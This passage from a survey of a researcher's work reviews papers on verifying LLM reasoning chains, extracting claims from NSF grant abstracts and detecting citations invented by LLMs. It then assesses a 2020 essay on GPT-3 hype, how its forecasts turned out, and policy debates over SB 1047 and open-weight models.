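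3. Add the step to the premises with that same probability, and otherwise discard it.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, then repeat the whole run many times.
5. Average the recorded numbers for each step.

The average is the step's score, and a step below a chosen threshold counts as an error. Suppose, in an invented chain, that step 1 has a probability of 0.8. Step 2 has a probability of 0.9 if step 1 is among the premises and 0.1 if it is not. The exact score for step 2 is then

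0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Step 3 is false, and the entailment model gives it 0 in every run, so it never becomes a premise. Step 4 follows only from step 3, so it also scores 0, though it would score 1 if step 3 were a premise.

A chain from the paper's tests shows the same pattern. It uses abstract rules such as "VD → H3", which lets the model derive H3 from VD. There are rules for the first, second and fourth steps below, but no rule "AZ → SG".

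| Step | Correct? | ARES | Checked against all earlier steps | LLM judging the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD → H3 | Yes | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H3 → AZ | Yes | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AZ → SG | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SG → C6 | No | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three methods catch the invented rule. Only ARES also rejects the step that depends on it.

### What the ARES guarantee covers

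The title promises "soundness guarantees", but the theorem is narrower than that suggests. It concerns how many runs are enough. For a chain of m steps, every estimated score is within ε of the exact score with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of runs N satisfies

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

For ten steps, 265 runs give a 90 per cent probability that every score is within 0.1 of the score the same entailment model would give after unlimited runs. If that model is confidently wrong about a step, more runs only give a more precise estimate of a wrong score. The theorem also assumes that the facts of the problem are correct, and the method cannot find an error within part of a step. Weiqiu You and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that ARES could create false confidence.

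Their results depend heavily on the entailment model. The scores below are macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, in per cent. The first three columns use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the last uses Qwen3-4B, a small model whose trained parameters are public.

| Benchmark | ARES | All earlier steps | LLM judging the whole chain | ARES with Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
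| PRMBench | 64.0 | 59.6 | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| DeltaBench | 70.8 | 69.9 | 38.1 | 49.8 |
| ClaimTrees | 90.3 | 49.1 | 62.8 | 72.3 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3 | 42.8 | 53.0 | 51.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 59.4 |

The average of 72.1 per cent is about eight points higher than the average obtained by taking the best competing method on each benchmark. ARES had the highest score in four of the eight combinations of benchmark and model, and in a fifth it scored 0.3 points below the LLM that judged the whole chain. The researchers found that Qwen3-4B often accepted whatever step came next, which gives ARES little useful information.

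ARES made its largest gains on ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes, datasets the researchers built themselves so that early errors would spread. On ClaimTrees chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89 per cent or higher, while the other methods dropped to between 30 and 40 per cent. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, which contain more natural reasoning, at least one simpler method did about as well. The researchers explain that errors spread less in such data and that annotators do not always mark the later steps as wrong. The results are strong evidence that ARES solves the problem of spreading errors, but weaker evidence that the problem matters much in everyday reasoning chains.

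ARES also requires more computation than a single check, although storing repeated answers reduced the number of samples to between 3 and 31 per cent of the theoretical number. Rao was the fourth of seven authors.

### Claims from grant abstracts

Rao and Weiqiu You shared first authorship of *NSF-SciFy* (2025), a paper presenting a dataset of scientific claims. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) publishes a summary of each grant it awards, and Rao, You and colleagues extracted 2.8 million claims from 412,155 summaries from 1970 to 2024. The largest earlier dataset in their comparison had 11,800 claims. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2026.

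They began with about 16,000 materials science grants and asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list each abstract's claims (statements presented as true) and investigation proposals (what the researchers planned to do). Asking for both at once worked better because Claude often mistook plans for facts when asked only for claims. Claude extracted 114,000 claims from these grants. For the full dataset, they instead used smaller models they had trained themselves, a detail that appears only in the appendix.

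To check the extraction, they sampled 120 grants from six fields. GPT-4o marked each extracted item right or wrong and looked for items that Claude had missed. PhD students verified its work on 20 abstracts. Precision for claims was high in every field, but recall was lower. In a separate check, 2.6 per cent of 802 claims from one of the small trained models were wrong, compared with 2.1 per cent for Claude. The small model's most common errors were stating cautious remarks as fact and overgeneralising.

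The researchers then tested whether small models could learn three tasks from the data. The scores below are for Mistral-7B, the better of the two models they tried. The "before" figures are derived from the improvements they report.

| Task | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a technical abstract for the public | BERTScore F1 (similarity in meaning) | 0.853 | 0.856 |
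| Extract claims | F1 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Extract investigation proposals | F1 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Training barely changed the rewriting but roughly doubled the scores for extraction. Those scores measure agreement with Claude's lists, so a small model's score does not rise when it finds a claim that Claude missed. The dataset also does not mark which claims are true. In the sample, 21 per cent of the "claims" were statements of a problem or a gap in knowledge, which are hard to test as findings.

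In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined nine datasets for deciding whether a document supports a claim, a task close to the stance detection of the Fake News Challenge. They had GPT-4o-mini write a reasoning chain for each of 30,400 examples and kept the 24,100 in which it reached the right label. Most of these chains matched a passage in the document to the claim. Few combined several sentences or checked a sequence of steps. Dropping the examples that GPT-4o-mini got wrong probably removed many of the hardest, so the datasets may require more reasoning than the study suggests.

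One of their examples shows that matching is not enough, because a model can reach a correct verdict after a false step. A specialised checker rejected "Water boils at 100C" because the document gave the temperature as 212F. Their own small model accepted the claim, but its chain of reasoning first states that 100C equals 100F and only later gives the right conversion.

### Withdrawn papers and false citations

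Rao has also studied errors in scientific papers. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) compiled WithdrarXiv, a collection of more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, with the authors' comments explaining the withdrawals. They sorted the reasons into ten categories. Chawla (2025) covered the release in a news item for *Nature*.

The collection is useful for testing automated peer review because it contains papers whose authors admit a serious mistake. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), by another group, started from the 6,018 papers in the critical-errors category. The group kept the 1,225 whose comments clearly identified the error and set aside 245 of them to test LLMs as reviewers.

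In 2026 Rao turned to the false citations that LLMs produce. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links that ten systems gave as sources. Between 5 and 18 per cent of the links did not work. The researchers classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it, and 3 to 13 per cent of all links were classed this way. They call these figures conservative, but a dead link to a page that once existed would also count as invented if the archive had never saved it.

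They found that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented a larger share of their links (10.7 per cent) than LLMs with ordinary web search (4.8 per cent). That comparison relies on two agents with very different results, as Google's invented 13.3 per cent of its links and OpenAI's 3.5 per cent.

The researchers also released urlhealth, a program that lets an LLM test its links and replace bad ones. With it, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because a site blocked it. It checks only whether a page exists, so a working link may not support the claim.

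A citation to a real paper can also contain errors. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch asked three LLMs with web search for the reference details of 931 papers. The models got 83.6 per cent of fields such as author or year right, but only 50.9 per cent of references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models relied on memory even when they could search.

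Rao and Callison-Burch then had the models correct their references with clibib, a program that fetches publishers' records. This raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3 per cent. That figure may be too high, because they had also used clibib to help build the answer key, although they checked the key against other databases.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) offer free software for grading tasks that have no answer key. It has an LLM assess a text against a list of criteria, one at a time, so that a good impression on one does not affect the others. On chemistry exam answers, it agreed with the human graders on 78.0 per cent of decisions, and on 80.7 per cent when given five graded examples. An older model trained for that task had reached 86.8 per cent. In a comparison of deep research agents, Google's scored significantly higher than OpenAI's when Claude Sonnet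 4.5 was the judge, but the difference was not significant with Gemini 3 Flash.

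## Public writing and views on AI, 2020 to 2026

### A newsletter that starts from X

Rao launched a newsletter as Page Street Labs in July 2020, three months before the start date listed in Rao's work history for the firm of that name. Rao published an essay on OpenAI's GPT-3 that month and two more pieces about it in August and November. The archive lists nothing further until August 2022, when a new post looked back on Page Street Labs as a "newsletter experiment". The newsletter is now called AI Research & Strategy. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, classes it as weekly but counts only 15 issues.

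Several of its subjects come from X, formerly Twitter, where Rao posts as @deliprao. The first essay begins with the weekend GPT-3 went viral there. Rao was one of many researchers who tweeted "GPT-3" and "hype" together to contain people's expectations, and he then wrote the essay to work out whether "hype" was the right word.

### What the GPT-3 essay argued

OpenAI released the large language model GPT-3 in 2020. The usual way to adapt such a model to a new task was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on labelled examples. GPT-3 could often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt instead, which is called few-shot learning. For example, a user might type three English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a fourth English word. The model would continue the pattern with a French word, without any change to its weights.

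In *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype* (2020), Rao gave GPT-3's few-shot learning, its ability to learn a task from a few examples, as the reason not to dismiss the model. Few-shot learning was not new, but he thought GPT-3 did it in a qualitatively different way from its predecessor, GPT-2. The ability was also unreliable. GPT-3 could handle complicated patterns and yet fail to learn to reverse a string of characters after 10,000 examples.

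Most people knew GPT-3 only from short videos, because OpenAI had given access to a limited number of users. Rao warned that the makers of these videos had picked the best results, so viewers should treat those results as the upper limit of what the technology could do. Rao had not used the model either, having avoided applying for access so as not to take on any obligation under OpenAI's terms of use.

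In the essay, Rao sorts people who talk about a new technology by how much direct experience or knowledge of it they have, and by whether they amplify it or play it down. He counts playing it down as part of the buzz, because even a dismissive post on a social network spreads the subject further.

| Position | Who is there | What their posts are worth, according to Rao |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the technology, amplifies it | Its creators, inventors with ideas for using it, a few people who see its promise before there is much evidence | Close attention, after checking with other researchers |
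| Knows less, amplifies it | Investors, first-time users, people showing off early access, futurists | A little, after a heavy discount |
| Knows less, plays it down | Cynics, contrarians, people who repost whatever their favourites say | Nothing |
| Knows the technology, plays it down | Survivors of earlier false alarms, researchers attached to older methods, people who find it too slow or expensive | Often informed, but liable to miss a real change |

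Rao reads the excitement of first-time users in these groups, for example, as a sign of demand, because someone who has never written code and suddenly sees a way to build an app is a likely customer for a start-up. He doesn't take it as evidence about the model's limits. He also warns readers about people at the far ends of the second axis, who will praise or attack anything to get a reaction.

Rao writes most candidly about researchers attached to older methods, because he had been one. In 2012 a deep neural network won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15 per cent against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Rao saw this as a continuation of existing progress and "didn't course-correct until 2013-2014". His essay mentions that Eugene Charniak, a pioneer of statistical NLP, made a similar confession in the preface to a deep learning textbook.

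This admission makes the essay more credible but weakens its first axis. By 2012 Rao had published on machine learning for five years and would have counted as knowledgeable, yet he reached the wrong conclusion. The advice to ignore uninformed sceptics is also too hasty, because a person with no training in machine learning can still notice that a demo video leaves out the failures, which is Rao's own complaint about the videos. The scheme has some merit as a shortcut, since few independent tests exist in the first week after a release and a reader cannot check every post. But it ranks speakers by background and presumed motive, and does not account for whether their earlier predictions came true.

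### How the forecasts turned out

In the essay, Rao made several predictions specific enough to check. The first was that others would reproduce GPT-3 and that the cost would drop significantly within a year. Rao put OpenAI's training budget at $10 million to $15 million and reasoned that, because the data were public, reproducing the model required only money and talent. A few large laboratories and select start-ups had both.

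That was a good forecast. By August 2021 Huawei and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs had each announced a model of about GPT-3's size. Meta offered researchers the weights of a third, OPT-175B, in May 2022, and the BigScience collaboration published a fourth, BLOOM, for anyone to download that July. In September 2022 the training company MosaicML put the price of a model of GPT-3's quality below $500,000. Costs fell a long way in a little over two years, though these figures do not show whether the drop in the first twelve months was as large as Rao expected.

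Rao also expected few-shot learning to spread early in the decade to images, video, speech and other data. DeepMind's Flamingo did this for images and video in April 2022, performing new tasks after a few examples. In January 2023 Microsoft described VALL-E, which could imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

Rao's prediction about Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has held up less well. Someone had compared GPT-3 to Bitcoin as a source of wealth. Rao called this absurd and offered to bet that the site would be "alive and teeming" with human programmers for several years. He would probably have won the bet if it had run for two years, but lost it if it had run for five. The site stayed busy until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues later estimated that activity fell by a quarter within six months, relative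 to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. By 2025 the monthly number of new questions had fallen to roughly its level in 2009, the year after the site opened.

Rao was also sceptical that computer-generated art would replace artists or flood the market. The essay was about an older wave of excitement over generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Rao expected to matter more in areas such as data compression and speech synthesis. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, produced the flood instead, beginning in 2022. Everypixel, a company that tracks stock images, estimated in August 2023 that people had made more than 15 billion pictures with such tools. Rao's prediction about volume was wrong, but whether these tools replace artists is still in dispute.

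In both of the weaker forecasts, Rao judged a whole line of technology by the systems of 2020. He advised against this elsewhere in the same essay, writing that people who rejected GPT-3 as too slow or too expensive were right for the present, but that research would remove many such limits.

In the essay, Rao proposed a business in which GPT-3 and human checkers would label data to train smaller conventional models. Rao and colleagues at Pennsylvania later used much the same approach in research, training small models on lists of scientific claims that Claude had extracted.

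### Copyright, a theft at Google and academic quarrels

By early 2024 the newsletter was covering disputes over LLMs. Rao wrote at least two long technical pieces on The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. Much of the case depends on how the models work. The Times showed GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI answered that training on public text is fair use and that such copying is a rare fault. In September 2026 all three parties asked the judge to rule before a possible trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). A ruling for the Times could disrupt business across the AI industry, while one for OpenAI would weaken publishers' control over their work.

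Another post starts with the arrest of a Google engineer for leaking AI secrets, which Rao had read about on Twitter that morning. The engineer was almost certainly Linwei Ding, whose arrest Tucker (2024) reported on 6 March in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*. Rao first guessed that someone had leaked the weights of Gemini, Google's LLM, and considered that "Not great, but not terrible either". Prosecutors actually accused Ding of taking confidential files, largely about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, while secretly working with two companies in China. A jury convicted Ding in early 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

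Two more posts deal with the research community. In the first, Rao describes academic AI Twitter as two films playing at once, with AI fighting humans in one and humans fighting each other in the other. In the second post, he asks what the "post-LLM era" is and whether it has begun. He seems to think it has, since he now advertises the newsletter as a guide to that era.

### Risk, open models and regulation

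Rao's views on AI policy are thinly documented. No dated, first-hand statement by Rao has come to light on extinction risk, licensing, competition with China or SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. Rao's documented statements from 2025 and 2026 are mostly in research papers, on narrower matters such as invented citations and how to check a model's reasoning. The best evidence of Rao's views on the wider questions is still the GPT-3 essay, which touches on two of them.

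Rao expected few-shot learning to put machine learning into more areas of life, and thought this would make work on bias, fairness, explainability, transparency and hostile uses more urgent. He did not include extinction among these concerns, and in the same essay he described claims that GPT-3 was sentient or generally intelligent as clueless or irresponsible. In the third issue of the newsletter, in November 2020, he argued that comparing such models with the human brain is a mistake.

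The best reply is that a list of problems drawn from present systems can miss those that come with stronger ones. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made this case in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, warning of severe risks from the next generation of AI. Rao's account of ImageNet supports the general point, since it describes experts who mistook a break in the trend for its continuation. An essay about GPT-3 is also weak evidence of what Rao thinks about the models of 2026.

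Rao also complained that outside researchers could study GPT-3 only by sending it text and reading the output, and hoped that OpenAI would open some models to closer inspection or that others would build open equivalents. The trained parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can run it, modify it, examine its internal calculations and repeat an experiment years later. Reliance on a closed model later affected Rao's own research, when OpenAI withdrew Codex, the model used for the Faithful CoT results.

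However, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, none of which it can do once the weights are public. OpenAI cited the ability to respond to misuse as one reason for offering GPT-3 only as a service. Rao's relaxed first reaction to a supposed leak of Gemini suggests that Rao was not very worried about this danger in 2024, but a passing remark about a leak that had not happened does not amount to a position on open weights.

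The same disagreement arose over SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). Its safety duties applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). The final version would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. It would not have required a license to train or release a model. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. *SB 1047 was vetoed but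 public commentary now can assist* quotes the bill's sponsors, who counted more than 70 academic researchers and over 120 employees of leading AI companies among their supporters.

According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the opponents included Meta, Google and more than 130 start-up founders. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed late amendments but still found substantial problems in the bill's basic design. Small companies, few of which would ever spend $100 million on training, build on models from large companies and worried that the bill would make it too risky for those companies to publish weights. Siddhartha Jain of Nvidia expressed this worry in a message attached to the *Open Letter* asking for a veto.

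TIME reported that some critics also believed the bill required a "kill switch" for open models. Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight* on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He wrote that the shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would take over responsibility for the result. This answers the kill switch objection but does not fully answer Jain, because most modifications are cheaper than that, and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for them.

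Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, raised a subtler objection in another message to the governor. He argued that if courts decide what counts as reasonable care, the safest course for a company is to copy what everyone else does, so safety methods would stop improving. Supporters could point out that the bill left developers to assess their own risks, so they were free to try better methods, but Chilson's concern was that companies would be afraid to do so.

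Rao's name is not among the 228 on a version of the *Open Letter* from the weeks before the veto, but Rao could have signed later.

The argument over open weights has since shifted to Chinese models. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies urged US policymakers to preserve access to models that people can download and run themselves, as TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban but favoured controls on models with dangerous capabilities or a high risk of misuse.
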